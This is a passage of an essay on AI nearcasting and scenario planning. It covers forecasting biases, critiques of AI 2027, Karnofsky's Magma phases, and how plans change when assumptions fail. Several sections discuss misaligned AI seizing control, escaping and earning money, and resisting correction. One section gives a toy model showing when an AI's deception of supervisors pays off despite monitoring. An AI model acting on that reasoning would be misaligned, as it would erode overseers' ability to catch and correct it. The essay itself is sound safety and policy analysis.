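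*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews many similar findings, including one in which people remained more confident a week later in a theory they had explained. It also describes Derek Koehler's view that concentrating on one outcome leads a person to assume temporarily that it is true, and then to judge the evidence by how well it fits. A nearcaster does this on purpose. Karnofsky warned readers that he would write "the alignment problem is difficult" when he meant that it was difficult in his "most easily-accessible picture" of events. This shorthand made his nearcast easier to read, but people tend to overestimate the likelihood of a picture that comes easily to mind.

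Writing several scenarios doesn't automatically help. Econlib (2006) describes exercises from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* in which experts worked through many possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Their probabilities added up to about 100% beforehand, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for the Canadian outcomes added up to 158%. Each story made its outcome seem likelier, and the experts didn't lower their estimates for the other outcomes to compensate. They also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so their accuracy fell.

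The most affected were experts working on their own subject who were "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded people who draw on many ideas. Foxes normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who reason from one large theory, but the hedgehogs dismissed the odd possibilities and avoided the error. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% and turn a 40% estimate into 25%, but it would not correct for the stories having inflated some estimates more than others.

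Treating an imagined event as certain can also help people look for its causes. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington compared how people explain events that are certain with how they explain events that may or may not happen. When people took an event as certain, they wrote longer explanations and gave more reasons that referred to specific happenings. Whether the event lay in the past or the future mattered little. The experiments measured what kinds of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct.

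A nearcaster can use both sets of findings by writing as if the event has happened while looking for causes, warning signs and possible interventions. The writer has to stop doing so when estimating the event's probability. Tversky and Kahneman made much the same distinction. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on probabilities, but potentially very misleading as the main way to estimate them.

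### The complaint against AI 2027

Marcus built his attack on *AI 2027* around these findings, likening readers' reactions to the Linda problem. He sympathised with its aim of getting people to prepare and called it masterful as an exercise in vividness, but he thought it used storytelling in place of forecasting. His main complaint was that *AI 2027* strung together many long shots, such as reliable research agents by the end of 2025, without estimating the probability of each or analysing the alternatives. In a footnote he conceded that *AI 2027* has two scenarios and that he was discussing the darker one.

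He then did his own calculation, assuming that the story needed eight independent developments and giving each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. The chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, which he called "indistinguishable from zero".

Marcus's result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose the first development has a 5% chance, but once it happens, each of the other seven has a 50% chance given those before it. The answer is then 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.04%, ten million times higher than his. Some of the steps are clearly related, since *AI 2027* expects AI that is good at research to help produce its successors. Marcus also wrote both that a missed step would push the timeline back, which is a reason to expect the same events later, and that the whole scenario fails if any step does. The second claim is true of the exact story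 but not of the broader danger, which might arise in many other ways.

His demand for probabilities doesn't depend on that calculation, and others have made the same demand. Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* criticizes AI 2027 for creating an "illusion of rigor" with impressive-looking models. The essay *Burdensome Details* had already raised the worry that futurists might produce detailed histories that seem far more plausible than they are. It adds that people who learn to spot the error when comparing a detailed story directly with a bare claim have not cured it, and readers of a scenario rarely see the two side by side.

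Marcus also thought *AI 2027* never explains how OpenBrain gets from each model to the next, and covers the gap by turning to politics at the difficult moments. He pointed out that its own appendix gives limited support to its dates. Of the three forecasters in the appendix (one of them a team), only one gave at least a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human programmers by 2027.

The team's published explanations answer part of this, although they are not direct replies to Marcus. Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. On the largest questions, such as whether AI would end up with goals of its own and how far the government would get involved, they wrote down what they thought most likely. They then added details they knew were improbable. For example, any specific set of goals for the AI was unlikely, so they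 chose one to which Lifland recalled assigning a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They wrote a second ending partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were.

Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that events had roughly a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. He and some of his co-authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He hoped the story would either make such short timelines feel plausible or get people to be specific about why they disagreed. The team planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and at least some critics answered with their own predictions. Lunt, who thought the scenario was way off, wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* to put a rival view on record.

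It is a reasonable defence of writing the scenario, but Marcus is right that the most important numbers were hard to find in it. A note added to the front page in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings", more than seven months after publication, explains that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, which readers could not learn from the title alone. The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030 and there is an 85% chance that AI does not arrive in 2027.

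### Keeping the estimate separate from the story

The simplest precaution is to estimate probabilities before writing. The planner lists the main ways events could go under the premise, gives them probabilities that add up to 100%, and dates the list. After finishing the scenario, the planner estimates again. If the chance of the written outcome has risen, the planner should be able to name the cause, such as a route nobody had thought of or a fact that turned up in the research. If the planner can't name one, the story itself probably raised the estimate, and the earlier figure should stand. *AI 2027* could not easily have done this with its later forecasts, since by then the timing was hard to change. Estimating from a dull draft, before anyone rewrites it to be gripping, should also help.

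Estimating counts instead of percentages can reduce errors about combined events. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack. 65% gave the second, narrower group the higher figure. When the questions asked "how many" of 100 men, only 25% made this error, and when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55, 11% did. A nearcaster can borrow the method by imagining 100 worlds in which the premise holds, estimating in how many the leading company warns the government and in how many the government intervenes, and only then estimating in how many both happen. Similar prompts helped much less with the Linda problem, so the method won't fix every estimate.

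Another precaution is to write a rival branch. Hirt and Markman found in two experiments that people judged an event's likelihood with less bias after explaining two possible outcomes instead of one. The second outcome did not have to be the opposite of the first, because explaining it led people to consider further possibilities. But a third experiment showed that it did have to be plausible. This seems to conflict with Tetlock's result, in which considering more futures made experts' judgments worse. One likely difference is that his experts explored many increasingly specific possibilities and raised the probabilities of all of them. It seems safest to write one or two serious rivals and to keep the combined probability of the scenario and its rivals within 100%.

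A rival scenario helps readers question only the events after the two scenarios diverge. The two endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to the committee's vote in 2027, so comparing them will make a reader think harder about whether to slow down. But it gives no reason to doubt that AI could automate programming by then, because that happens in both. A rival meant to test the timeline would have to diverge much earlier, perhaps with agents that stay unreliable for years.

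Planners often write a branch in which their own plan fails, an exercise called a premortem. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that the exercise reduces overconfidence, but that people who did it also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. An AI company that imagines its safety plan failing may be too quick to blame a reckless competitor. It should also write a version in which the competitor behaves well and the company's own tests miss the problem.

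Finally, the planner has to separate the robust themes from the details, which Karnofsky considered part of the basic difficulty of this work. One test is to replace a detail with a reasonable alternative and see whether any recommendation changes. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills people with a biological weapon. Lifland said that the team regarded a disaster as overdetermined once everyone was deferring to AI systems with the wrong goals, and that the weapon was only the mechanism they had picked. If the AI used a different weapon, the advice not to hand over control would stay the same, but a recommendation to spend heavily on vaccines might change.

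A specific scenario can be unlikely even when a conclusion drawn from it is likely. Suppose a planner can think of five sets of goals an AI might acquire, each with a 15% chance, and the AI can end up with only one of them. A story about any one set is probably wrong. But if all five would lead the AI to resist correction, the chance that it resists is at least 75%. The planner can write the scenario around one set of goals and base the plan on the 75% chance of resistance.

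## Working out goals and interventions inside the near-term world

Once a planner has a premise and a scenario, the planner decides what the people in the scenario should try to achieve. Karnofsky began with the two ways Magma's choices could lead to catastrophe. The company might train a misaligned AI, one with goals nobody intended, that takes control from humans, as Cotra feared. Karnofsky calls this action risk. Magma's leaders could avoid it by refusing to build anything so dangerous, but then somebody else might build it, perhaps with less care. He calls this inaction risk.

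It follows that Magma should try to make it less likely that a careless actor causes a catastrophe, without causing one itself. An invented example shows why the company's spare months matter so much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone else's AI causes a catastrophe if Magma stays out, and that Magma's AI, once at work, would cut this to 5%. If Magma deploys at once, its own system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then

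1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.24,

which is a little better than staying out. Now suppose Magma first spends a year on safety and brings its own risk down to 5%, while running a 4% risk that somebody else causes a catastrophe in the meantime. The total falls to

1 − 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.13.

If the risk during that year were 20% instead of 4%, the total would be about 28%, and Magma would do better to deploy immediately.

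Karnofsky divides what follows into three phases. Phase 1 lasts until Magma has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Phase 2 lasts until there is very little risk of anyone in the world deploying misaligned AI, and Phase 3 is everything after that. He avoids saying that Magma "solves" alignment at the end of Phase 1, because he expects new alignment problems to arise as systems become more capable.

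### Phase 1: making one system safe

Magma's main job in Phase 1 is to make its own AI safe enough to use. Karnofsky wants a system that pursues what its users would want if they fully understood its actions, answers questions honestly, lets people correct it or shut it down, and makes its reasoning easy to follow. He knew of no training method that reliably produces any of these properties, so he would have Magma aim for all of them and then test the system rigorously. Some tests would give the system a fake opportunity to seize power, because a misaligned system might behave well until it had a real one.

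All this costs money and reduces performance. Shlegeris describes Magma as choosing where to use its slack. It could use a less intelligent model than the best it can train, insist on reasoning that people can read, or keep its AI away from jobs where a single bad action would be disastrous. It could also pay humans to do work that an AI would do faster.

For security, Magma has to stop thieves from taking the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and contain systems it does not yet trust. It should look for deals with competitors and freely share whatever helps others avoid an accident, such as demonstrations of AI deceiving its supervisors or methods that reduced this deception.

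IAIA, the imagined international agency, tries to get other developers to behave like Magma. It tracks every major AI project, including how close each is to something dangerous and what safety testing it does. In most of Karnofsky's analysis, IAIA's main tool is informal legitimacy. Its recommendations are so well argued that governments follow them by default, and he does not assume that it can give orders. It could also offer rewards. For example, companies that sell computing power might give preference to developers IAIA endorses.

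Both organisations have to be selective about what they share. A careless developer who obtained Magma's weights could deploy the model with little further work, so the weights stay secret. Advice on closing a common security hole can go to everyone. Safety research and evidence of danger fall in between, because research on making AI safe often helps to make it powerful too, and proof that AI is dangerous also shows how much it can do. Karnofsky would share such material with cautious companies but not with the public. He left open how to decide which companies are cautious, which is a serious gap because any company that wants the material has a reason to appear cautious.

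### Phases 2 and 3: dealing with everyone else's systems

Once Magma trusts one of its systems, it can use that system to reduce inaction risk. The AI can work on aligning its more powerful successor. It can also find and patch security holes that a misaligned system would exploit, and search for signs that such a system is already active. Ordinary commercial use helps as well. Shlegeris gives the example of an escaped AI that tries to earn money for computers by proofreading. If safe AI systems already do that work cheaply, the escaped AI will earn very little.

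IAIA can now set stricter standards. It might require any system above a certain capability level to do as well on alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best methods available from anyone. It might also reserve some of the most valuable AI products for countries that let it inspect their projects. Both organisations would have to guard against people misusing well-behaved AI. Karnofsky treated this subject briefly because he found little earlier work to draw on.

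He hoped that careful developers would keep their lead because people would trust their systems and use them widely, bringing in money and research help to build the next generation. He gave several reasons why this might fail. Safety methods that work on one generation may not work on the next. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage in a world full of safe ones. Careless developers might also outspend the careful ones.

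In that case, Karnofsky would have IAIA ask governments to suppress dangerous AI development worldwide, as they have suppressed chemical weapons and ozone-damaging gases. He was willing for this effort to include cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. He also considered whether Magma should ever deploy a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe if someone else would otherwise deploy a more dangerous one. He called this "a true last resort" and warned that any actor will be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it goes first.

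That warning applies to inaction risk in general. Magma's case for building transformative AI depends entirely on Magma being more careful than whoever would build it otherwise, and several companies could believe this about themselves at once. Karnofsky stipulated that Magma is a good actor, but a real company that borrows his reasoning has to show that it is one.

In Phase 3 the danger comes mainly from people. Some governments may try to use advanced AI to take power from others and keep it permanently. If several are close to dominating the world, Magma might back a coalition it considers beneficial, while IAIA tries to broker a settlement. If the world is still made up of many governments that mostly respect one another's borders, Karnofsky would use AI to make people more capable and more likely to care about everyone's good. This is the vaguest part of his analysis, probably because,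 as he acknowledged, the world might be very unfamiliar by then, and assuming a world like today's no longer helps much.

### The facts that make an action possible

A list of goals can include things nobody is able to do, so the planner also needs to know what would make each action possible, as Stein-Perlman asks. Here are those facts for three of Magma's and IAIA's actions.

A deal with rivals needs a recognised leader, as Karnofsky pointed out, and probably also rivals who would like to slow down. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky rejected the common view that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, a promise to slow down together would not appeal to most rivals, though shares in the likely winner could still tempt them because shares pay off in money.

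Monitoring requires access, a way to measure danger and people who can interpret the results. A private IAIA would need permission to get access, while an official one could have legal authority to require it. Karnofsky suggests that AI chips could have features that let others check how their owners use them. He compares this to the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets member countries make observation flights over one another's territory. An inspector who can see a training run still has to judge whether the resulting system is dangerous, and in 2022 there was no agreed way to do that. Karnofsky therefore wanted people to start developing measurement methods and training experts, but thought it was too early to push for a regulator.

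Government suppression needs officials who believe the danger is real and who hear about it from someone they already trust. Karnofsky worried that a badly handled warning would persuade a government only that AI is powerful and that it had better deploy the most advanced systems before its rivals. The demonstrations that Magma publishes in Phase 1 could convince officials of the danger, but their trust has to come from relationships built years earlier, so a laboratory that might one day ask for drastic action should already know whom it would call.

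Stein-Perlman compiled lists of the kinds of actions that states and AI laboratories can take, to help planners who are short of ideas. The actions for states include funding research and nationalising companies, and those for laboratories include merging with a competitor and making themselves transparent to an auditor. Such lists are useful because there are probably excellent actions that an actor would gladly take but would never think of. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that lists of familiar actions are of limited help, because they won't include original ones.

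*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan for a developer also called Magma, ranks interventions partly by how much they gain from an early start. It puts strong security near the top, because the best protection requires government agencies to spend time trying to break in. Preparing to use AI for safety research also ranks high. If AI made that research ten times faster for eight months, a company could make 80 months' worth of progress, but only if it had worked out beforehand what to ask the AI for and how to check the results.

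Its most contentious advice is that Magma should develop AI at close to full speed until AI has made AI research perhaps three times faster. The argument is that going faster reduces safety only a little while systems are still fairly weak, and that slowing down becomes more valuable later. But if all the companies that consider themselves responsible follow this advice, they will reach the dangerous period with competitors close behind and less time to spare.

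*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* adds an ending that Karnofsky's phases lack, in which Magma drops out of the race, puts its resources into safety and hopes that the sacrifice makes its warnings more credible. The plan treats a company's position in the race as perhaps the most decisive factor in this choice, with more reason to drop out if it is lagging. But a commenter guessed that if the leading company shut down and explained why, there might be a 15% chance that the other major actors would listen, while a company further back would probably be ignored. Dropping out is therefore more likely to influence others when the company has more to give up.

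### Lifland and Siegmann's reply

Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Charlotte Siegmann responded to Karnofsky with a different plan for Magma. Magma would still align its own AI and try to stop misaligned ones, but it would also help other careful companies align theirs. The leading laboratories would agree in advance to deploy whichever AI was best aligned, whoever built it. Lifland and Siegmann did not think Karnofsky would object, and presented the plan as a way of taking his "caution" frame seriously.

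They argue that luck plays a large part in alignment. The company that invests the most in safety may still choose the wrong research and not end up with the safest AI. In their toy model, each AI has an alignment score, and the value of the future is the square of that score. Magma's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and a rival's anywhere from 0.25 to 1.25 because it has invested less. The expected value of the future is about 1.08 with Magma's AI and 0.65 with the rival's, so without further information Magma should deploy its own.

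Magma then runs a test that halves its uncertainty about its own score. If the new range is centred on c, the expected value of using Magma's AI becomes c² + 0.02, which is below 0.65 when c is below about 0.79. Since c could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, there is roughly a 30% chance that Magma will come to prefer its rival's AI. The exact figure depends on invented inputs, but a company that would deploy its own system whatever the tests showed is wasting much of the tests' value.

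The plan has practical problems, some of which Lifland and Siegmann raised. Deploying a historic technology brings prestige, so a company's leaders may find it hard to let someone else do it. Lifland and Siegmann guessed that helping rivals and negotiating the agreement might take 1 to 36 months even in the most favourable scenarios, while Magma has 6 to 24 months. The companies would also need a test whose results they all accepted, so they should probably agree on one before anybody knows whose AI it will favour.

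Lifland and Siegmann were also less hopeful than Karnofsky about Phase 1. He had argued that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make deception much less rewarding for an AI. They replied that supervisors must also know how likely they are to catch it, and must rarely punish honest work by mistake.

As an invented example, suppose honest work earns an AI 1 point and successful deception earns 2. Supervisors think they catch half of all deception and set the penalty at 2 points, so they expect deception to earn nothing on average. If they really catch only 5%, deception earns an average of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 points, more than honesty does. Raising the penalty to 30 points lowers that average to 0.4. But if supervisors also mistake 5% of honest work for deception, honesty earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55, and the AI still does better by deceiving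 them. An AI also may not care about its score in the way this calculation assumes.

They then estimated the chance that Magma avoids an AI-caused existential catastrophe, given Karnofsky's premise. Lifland said 25% and thought a few months of full-time work might move his estimate to anywhere between 10% and 50%. He added up the probabilities of four routes to success: 10% for an unforeseen theoretical insight, and 5% each for a more fundamental theory of how intelligent agents work, a collection of imperfect techniques that turns out to be enough, and reading a network's internal workings well enough to redirect its goals.

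Siegmann's estimate was 56%, with a range of 42% to 78%. She put the chance that AI would try to do what its users intend, without months of extra work, at between 10% and 60%. If it didn't, there was a 50% chance that Magma would have advanced AI assistants to help fix the problem. With them, it would succeed 50% to 90% of the time, and without them 10%. The midpoints of these ranges give

0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.61,

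close to the 56% from her own model, which used the ranges themselves.

So two people who accepted the same premise and wrote the same reply differed by a factor of more than two. They disagreed mostly about how hard alignment is, which fixing the company, the training method and the time available had not settled.

Lifland and Siegmann both thought that extra effort would change the odds very little. They wanted to know what doubling the effort on AI risk would do, but found it easier to imagine losing half of the people working on it, weighted by talent. They measured the effect as the share of the remaining chance of safety that would be lost. For example, if the risk rose from 20% to 25%, the chance of safety would fall from 80% to 75%, a loss of 6.25%. Lifland estimated a loss of 3% and Siegmann 0.4%. At those rates, halving the effort would raise Lifland's forecast of the risk for Magma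 from 75% to 75.75% and Siegmann's from 44% to about 44.2%.

Lifland's explanation was that success depends mostly on how hard the problem turns out to be, which nobody controls. Interventions can still be worthwhile, because three quarters of a percentage point is a great deal when the outcome is an existential catastrophe. They also asked about the number of people at work, whereas Karnofsky cared most about how leading companies behave, including whether they pay for safety measures they already know about. A company could decide to pay for those measures without anyone new joining the field.

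### Ranking research by what Magma would use

Shlegeris used the nearcast to decide what to work on himself. He asked which technical research, done now, would improve the plan of a laboratory that was in Magma's position and handled it sensibly. He grouped the projects by why he expected them to help.

| Kind of research | Why it might improve Magma's plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to go | It already works, and Magma would obviously use it | Training AI to point out flaws in other AI's work |
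| Worst-case techniques | Once finished, it would work however AI turns out | Methods with a theoretical argument that they hold for any system |
| Demonstrations of failure | It shows the feared misbehaviour in a controlled setting | Checking whether a model will deceive its supervisors |
| Low-hanging fruit | It is cheap and looks relevant | A new method that one student can try in a few months |
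| Big if true | It would be extremely valuable if it succeeded | Reading a network's internal workings |

Shlegeris was especially keen on demonstrations of failure because they would make other research easier to judge. In 2023 he had little evidence on whether most of the cheap techniques addressed the real danger. Once somebody had produced a model that misbehaved in the way he feared, researchers could try many techniques and see which ones stopped it. He said that research into how neural networks work internally would be no use to someone who had to align a powerful system the next day, though he considered it worth funding for its potential. He expected that as transformative AI approached, there would be too little time left for such speculative work or for worst-case techniques.

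He was unsure whether the exercise had been worth the trouble. He guessed that imagining the future might have made his previous year's research twice as good as it would have been had he spent almost no time on it, but not much better than that. He could also imagine wishing, a year later, that he had just run more experiments. This is one researcher's fairly lukewarm judgement of his own work, so it gives only weak support to ranking research this way. The method did at least make him give a reason for each project, which others could then dispute.

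### Asking what happens next

The same approach works for policies. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 essay from AI Futures Project, Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo propose that anyone with a plan for advanced AI should try to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next. Turner and Kokotajlo suggest also asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests.

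One proposal is that governments should respond to automation by retraining workers, as they have before. Turner and Kokotajlo ask the writer to imagine AI that can do all office work, so that displaced workers move into manual jobs or jobs in which customers insist on a human. The writer then has to work out whether there are enough of those jobs, and how soon automated researchers could design robots for the manual ones. Retraining worked in the past because new machines left other jobs for people to do, which this scenario lacks. The goal of beating China to advanced AI has a different weakness, for which they quote the writer Gwern. If the United States wins by a year but hasn't decided what to do with that year, China will have similar AI by the end of it, and winning will have achieved little.

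Their best evidence that the method works comes from their own planning. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, they realised that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it. They found the problem by writing events in order, as a nearcaster does, and finding it changed what they thought governments should do now.

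The test suits some proposals better than others. The essay applies it to a law making AI developers liable for damage, using the point in the middle of *AI 2027* when a company must either keep using an AI it does not trust or lose its lead to a Chinese competitor. The law seems to make no difference at that point, but a supporter could reply that it is meant to prevent smaller harms, or that a different scenario is more likely. For such modest policies, the AI Futures Project recommends finding a scenario in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the expected course of events to reach it.

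Passing the test isn't enough to show that a policy is good. Turner and Kokotajlo compare the test to requiring a blueprint from every firm that bids for a building contract, which rules out hopeless bids but doesn't determine the winner. They also acknowledge that a good policy must work in other plausible worlds.

One commenter on the essay objects to the question about equilibrium, arguing that leaders sometimes act from pride or on a whim, and that a public insult from one head of state could change another's AI policy without altering either country's interests. The essay partly allows for this in a footnote, which says that actors do not always pursue their interests well and that the writer should explain why when they don't. A planner could run the scenario twice, once with a calculating leader and once with an impulsive one, and see whether the policy works in both cases.

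Governments can use the method with scenarios someone else has written. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the UK government published in June 2026, describes five possible futures and deliberately leaves out any British policy response. An official can therefore add a proposed policy to each future and work out what changes, without first removing the effects of a response already in the scenario.

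The same test applies to Karnofsky's own plan. In Phase 2, IAIA might restrict some of the most valuable AI products to countries that accept inspections. A country that refuses then has a strong reason to steal the technology, and perhaps the ability. If it succeeds, the restriction has turned a customer into an unsupervised competitor. The policy therefore depends on Magma's security being able to withstand a determined government by the time the restriction begins, so Magma would have to start working on that security in Phase 1 or earlier.

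## Stating how the real world will differ and what each difference changes

A nearcast gives advice for a world like today's, but nobody expects the real world to match that premise exactly, so planners have to correct the advice before using it. They start by stating how they expect the real world to differ, describing each difference clearly enough for someone else to dispute it.

A strategist who rejects a nearcast's advice should have to say which difference between the assumed world and the real one makes it wrong, rather than just call it naive. Suppose the advice is that Magma should spend a year testing its most powerful system before using it. The strategist might object that no company will have a year to spare, or that a government will have taken the decision away from the company. These objections lead to different plans. If companies will lack time, somebody could try to get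 them more through an agreement. If officials will decide, the advice about testing should go to them.

Some critics will think the advice is wrong even in the assumed world. Lifland and Siegmann, for instance, shared the premise but disagreed about Magma's odds. A critic can find a fault in the reasoning under the premise or name a way the real world differs that makes the conclusion wrong. A critic who can do neither has some reason to take the conclusion more seriously.

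Planners need this discipline because they lose track of what they expect. *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), from the American research institute RAND, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders did not expect to fail or had "forgotten" they were making. The US Army, for example, long assumed that it would keep a large force in Europe. In an earlier RAND report of the same name, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) list several ways this could have ended: an enemy might have overrun Europe, the Europeans might have asked the Army to leave, or American voters might have demanded a withdrawal. Instead, the threat to Europe disappeared, which they say planners would not have picked as the most plausible outcome.

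The method works only on advice that involves a choice. Dewar and colleagues studied an Army list that ranked all the modernisation projects worth considering, without regard to cost. The list revealed little about what the Army expected, because it covered almost anything that could happen. It reflected a particular view of the future only after officials had cut it to fit a budget. A nearcast that recommends more safety research, better security and more diplomacy has the same weakness, since hardly any difference between the assumed world and the real one could make that advice wrong. The recommendations need to include what should come first or what to give up.

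### From a difference to a changed plan

The planner can treat each expected difference in four steps.

1. State the difference, say when it should hold, and give it a probability. "Competition will be stronger" is too vague. "When the first company comes within a year of transformative AI, at least two others will be less than three months behind" is specific enough.
2. Ask which goal it changes. Something the planner wanted in the assumed world may no longer matter, or may no longer be enough.
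3. List the interventions that become more useful, less useful or impossible, checking the conditions that made each one possible under the premise.
4. Look for other differences that tend to come with it. Put them in one bundle and estimate the probability that they all hold.

A difference that changes no goal and no intervention can come off the list, however likely it is.

Bundling related differences can considerably change the estimated probability of each combination. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance of a slow takeoff and a 50% chance that several companies are nearly equal when it begins. If the two were unrelated, both would hold with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and neither would hold with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. But a slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up, so the planner might put the chance of near-equal companies at 70% if takeoff is slow,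 while keeping the overall chance at 50%. Both then hold with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and neither holds with probability 0.32. A planner who treated the differences as unrelated would underestimate the probability of both the world that departs most from the premise and the one that departs least.

Dewar and colleagues generally advise against exploring combinations of failed assumptions, because M assumptions that might fail give 2^M − 1 combinations. Five assumptions already give 31. They prefer to examine each failure separately unless a particular combination clearly has important effects of its own. This saves much work, but a planner who follows the rule strictly could miss the connection between takeoff and competition.

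Other researchers have tried to model all the connections. Convergence Analysis describes a model by Clarke and colleagues with 26 parameters that influence the chance of an existential catastrophe, directly or through one another. The model shows how a change in one parameter affects the risk, but it takes a lot of work to build and is easy to get wrong. For a nearcast with five differences, drawing arrows between them on paper is probably enough. Two differences are worth bundling if one makes the other much more likely, or if together they change an intervention in a way that neither would alone.

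### Five differences from the Magma premise

The table applies the procedure to the Magma nearcast. The probabilities are invented, and each refers to the world when transformative AI is close.

| Expected difference | Probability | Changed goal | Interventions that gain | Interventions that lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later arrival: more than 15 years after the nearcast | 50% | Build knowledge and institutions that will last | Basic alignment research, training experts, gradual regulation | Fixes for today's models, plans built around today's companies |
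| Slower takeoff: many small deployment decisions | 60% | Limit the total risk from a long series of releases | Incident reports, rules that cover every release | One long delay before one deployment |
| New training paradigm | 25% | Work out again where the danger lies and who can create it | Tests that suit any kind of AI, watching for new methods | Controls on chips, safety methods designed for human feedback |
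| Several near-equal companies | 50% | Make the least careful of the leaders more careful | Common standards, shared safety research | Deals that need a clear leader |
| Strong government involvement | 55% | Help officials, as well as executives, decide well | Advice to governments, inspections, treaties | Voluntary promises by companies |

If advanced AI arrives later, this mainly helps work that takes a long time. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares strategies under different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty, and favours cooperative development when alignment is easy and transformative AI is further off, because regulation can then develop gradually and society has time to adapt. But a long wait makes some preparation obsolete. The company that leads in 20 years may not exist yet, and an official whose trust a laboratory has earned may have retired by then.

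Karnofsky described relaxing his premise by imagining AI that takes longer to develop and is less likely to come simply from current techniques. It makes sense to combine these changes, since a longer wait gives researchers more time to find a different method. Combining them also changes the advice about basic research. If a later arrival were the only change, a twenty-year project on how today's neural networks work might look attractive. But if the method has probably changed by then, the planner should prefer research that would also apply to other kinds of AI.

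In a slower takeoff, Magma might make 20 small release decisions in a year, as in Karnofsky's example. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Executives might reject an 18% risk in a single decision but accept each 1% risk because the release is profitable and resembles the last one. Magma's spare months are also less useful, because the company can't use six of them on every release. It would do better to set a limit on total risk at the start of the year and count each release against it. But a slow takeoff lets the company learn from failures while its models are still fairly weak, so the risk per release might fall. That makes incident reports much more useful than they would be with only one deployment.

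The effect of a shift away from the current paradigm depends on what replaces it. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas distinguishes 11 proposed pathways to advanced AI. If companies get there by using ever more computing power, governments can control AI partly by controlling chips. If the decisive step is a scientific insight, a small team without a large computing budget might suddenly build a very powerful system, and inspectors who watch data centres could miss it. If advanced AI comes from linking brains to computers, the main policy questions would concern consent and privacy.

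Even without a new paradigm, an intervention can fail because it relies on a technical threshold that goes out of date. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which initially defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective. A planner who recommends a limit on computing power should therefore say who will revise it and what evidence would justify dropping it.

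If several companies were nearly equal, some of Karnofsky's deals would be harder, because no company would be clearly ahead. Magma could still keep its spare months if its rivals were equally cautious, so those months depend on how careful the least careful leading company is. The agreement Lifland and Siegmann proposed, to deploy whichever AI is best aligned, would also become more valuable, because with four evenly matched companies, for example, each would have only a 25% chance of having built the best-aligned system.

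Strong government involvement is too broad to treat as one difference. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four possible responses to advanced AI:

- Light-Touch: private companies continue to develop AI with limited government intervention.
- US National Project: the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide.
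- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and may later use them together.
- Threat of Sabotage: countries slow one another down by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

The Magma premise most resembles Light-Touch. The team expects governments to step in as AI becomes important to their economies and armed forces, so it doubts that Light-Touch is stable. The team favours a halt and considers the other three scenarios unacceptably dangerous. A planner who disagrees can still distinguish between the scenarios, because the same intervention can help in one and do harm in another.

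IAPS's *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, for example, compares nine visions of how AI could go well and finds that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of them. Under Threat of Sabotage, however, security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival countries to see one another's progress and interfere with it. Near-perfect security could upset that balance. The paper also finds that a larger American lead over China looks less valuable in visions for preserving an international balance of power. The planner should therefore divide the invented 55% between the three kinds of strong involvement, perhaps 25% for a national project, 20% for an off switch and 10% for mutual threats, and trace the effects of each separately.

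### The probability at which a plan should change

Even a likely difference may not change what the planner should do first. The planner can check by comparing interventions under different probabilities of that difference.

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects that cost the same. One prepares tests for a single leading company to run before a major deployment. The other drafts a common safety standard for many companies to apply to every release. The standard is most useful if takeoff is slow *and* several companies are nearly equal. For simplicity, assume each project is as valuable in every other world as in the nearcast.

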